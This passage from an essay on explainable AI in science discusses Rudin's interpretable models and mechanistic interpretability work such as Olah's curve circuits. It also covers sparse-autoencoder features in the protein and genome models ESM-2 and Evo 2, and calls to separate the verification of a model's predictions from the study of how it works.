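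Rudin's claim is much weaker where the inputs are pixels, sounds or long sequences. A single pixel means nothing by itself, and no short list of rules about amino acids predicts protein structure nearly as well as AlphaFold 2. Rudin's recommendation also covers images, for which she points to networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures. Such a network might identify a bird partly because its wing looks like a wing in a training picture. When Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues introduced the design in 2019, it was nearly as accurate as ordinary networks at telling bird species apart. But calling such a model its own explanation is too generous, because it makes the comparisons internally, in terms that people cannot read. In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that changes to an image too small for people to notice could make the network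 match part of it with something that looked quite different.

Even a model that anyone can read describes the world only as well as its data and assumptions allow, as the two instruments showed. But a readable model gives people a good chance of noticing something odd. When Rich Caruana and colleagues fitted one to pneumonia patients' records in 2015, anyone could see that it rated patients with asthma as low risk, as the network that Sullivan discusses did. The researchers could remove that part by hand, though they still needed doctors to explain the pattern.

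Rudin's advice is very good for a scientist with a table of meaningful measurements, and it avoids any doubt about whether g matches h. But it does not help much with the problems that led scientists to use deep networks.

### Studying a network like an organism

For those problems, Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, recommend investigating a network the way biologists investigate a living thing. They criticize most XAI research for following a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which researchers choose one method for one kind of user with one question. LIME may help an engineer compare two classifiers, and a counterfactual may help someone who wants a loan, but Kästner and Crook think that no number of such answers will explain how the system works as a whole. Without that explanation, it is hard to predict what a network will do in a new situation.

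One example is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A heat map would highlight the label, but it would not explain why the network classified the image by the written word rather than the fruit. Researchers who examined the network's internal units found some that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This finding made the mistake easy to understand and would have allowed someone to predict it. The case is a good answer to reliabilists, since ordinary tests had not revealed the weakness.

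Kästner and Crook's main case is a study by Chris Olah and colleagues of how InceptionV1, an image classifier, detects curves. For each unit in the early layers, the team generated an image that made the unit respond as strongly as possible. They then sorted the units into families, such as line detectors and curve detectors, and traced the connections from the curve detectors back to the input. Simple edge detectors feed into units that detect short lines, which feed into early curve detectors and then into full ones. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences are enough to describe what it does.

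The team then tried to prove themselves wrong. To check whether the units were responding only to particular curved objects, they showed the network artificial curves in different colours, with and without filling. The units responded to all of them. Finally, one team member used the description to set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, and it responded to images in much the same way as the original. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, and it is much more demanding than the usual tests of a heat map. A wrong description would probably have produced a detector that behaved differently.

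Under the definition used so far, this is still post-hoc explanation, because the researchers studied a finished network without changing it. It differs from other post-hoc explanations because it has to match the network's working parts as well as its outputs. That answers the complaint that a surrogate uses a different algorithm from the model it explains.

One worry is that mechanistic interpretability will not scale to large models. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already had 175 billion parameters. Kästner and Crook reply that nobody needs to examine every parameter, because the same patterns recur throughout a network, and that researchers can automate part of the work. Critics also say that decades of neuroscience have not explained the brain. Kästner and Crook answer that a network is much easier to study, because researchers can read every weight and run any experiment they like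 on it. Researchers may also need new concepts to describe what they find, as biologists did.

These replies justify trying to achieve the "holistic" understanding that Kästner and Crook want, but the curve circuit doesn't show that anyone can achieve it. The circuit explains one ability in the early layers of one image classifier. Knowing how a network detects curves doesn't explain why it mistook a particular dog for a wolf. For now, mechanistic research, like post-hoc explanation, produces separate findings, although its findings are better tested.

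### Protein and genome models

Kästner and Crook expect this kind of research to become important for scientific understanding, and biologists have begun to try it on their own models. In *InterPLM*, Elana Simon and James Zou (2025) studied ESM-2, a network trained to fill in missing amino acids in proteins. Using sparse autoencoders, they found up to 2,548 features in a single layer that matched known biological concepts, such as binding sites. These features covered up to 143 concepts. They found at most 46 individual units that matched a concept. They also used the features to suggest labels missing from protein databases.

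Garyk Brixi and colleagues (2025) did something similar with Evo 2, a network trained on DNA from all the main branches of life. They found features for the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes, and one that responded to viral DNA in bacterial genomes. That feature also responded to the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store as a defence against later infections. This is some evidence that the network had learned what viral DNA is like, not just where it usually occurs. But the feature could still be responding to some other property that viral DNA tends to have.

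These findings are impressive because nobody had trained either network to recognise binding sites or viruses. They also count against the view that what networks learn is too alien for people to recognise. But the researchers identified the features by comparing them with existing knowledge. A feature that matches nothing in the databases might be a discovery or a quirk of the network or the autoencoder, and examining the network won't show which. The missing labels are a modest exception, because biologists can check them one at a time.

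Oh and Jin's argument about faithful explanations applies here, since an account of a network's mechanism still describes only the network. Researchers who analyzed the model that counts cans could confirm their account of it by every test that Olah's team used and still not know how the shop assistant built the display. Similarly, a complete description of the circuits in AlphaFold 2 might show only a clever way of comparing related sequences, with nothing that corresponds to a chain folding up in a cell, or it might show real physics. To find out which, biologists would have to compare the circuits with what they know about folding from experiments.

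### Separating the two jobs

Some critics no longer want to use one set of methods both to justify relying on a model and to make it intelligible. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), written by more than forty researchers from universities and companies, calls for the field to move on from post-hoc explanation. One of them is Stefan Haufe, whose group studied suppressor variables.

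They propose verification for people who have to decide whether to use a system's output. Qualified experts would test the system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and scientific communities would agree on protocols for certifying it, without anyone having to claim how it works. For people who want to understand the system itself, they propose "model-centered interpretability", the technical study of what the network computes, without making claims about the world outside the network. They also call for better philosophical foundations and for systems designed for the needs of particular user groups.

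They argue in part that post-hoc explanation is paradoxical, because a model would no longer be a black box if people could understand a completely faithful explanation of it. Like Rudin's similar objection, this argument overlooks explanations that are incomplete but true.

The evidence Afroogh and colleagues give about users is more persuasive. They cite a review by Robert Hoffman and colleagues of 34 XAI systems published between 2019 and 2021. Most offered fairly shallow information, such as which features mattered. Few let users explore and adapt the system interactively, although this helped people understand it most. But Afroogh and colleagues deliberately limit their criticism to explanations meant to win users' trust. A biologist who uses Shapley values to choose her next experiment is not asking anyone to trust the model, so most of the criticism does not apply to her.

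Separating prediction, the study of models and scientific explanation is useful in science. A chemist who wants to know whether a drug will fit a protein can rely on a verified prediction of the protein's shape, and a computer scientist can study how AlphaFold 2 makes that prediction. Neither activity is meant to explain why the protein folds. Afroogh and colleagues reserve the term "scientific explanation" for accounts based on causes, domain knowledge or experiments, and explaining protein folding in that sense still requires studying proteins.
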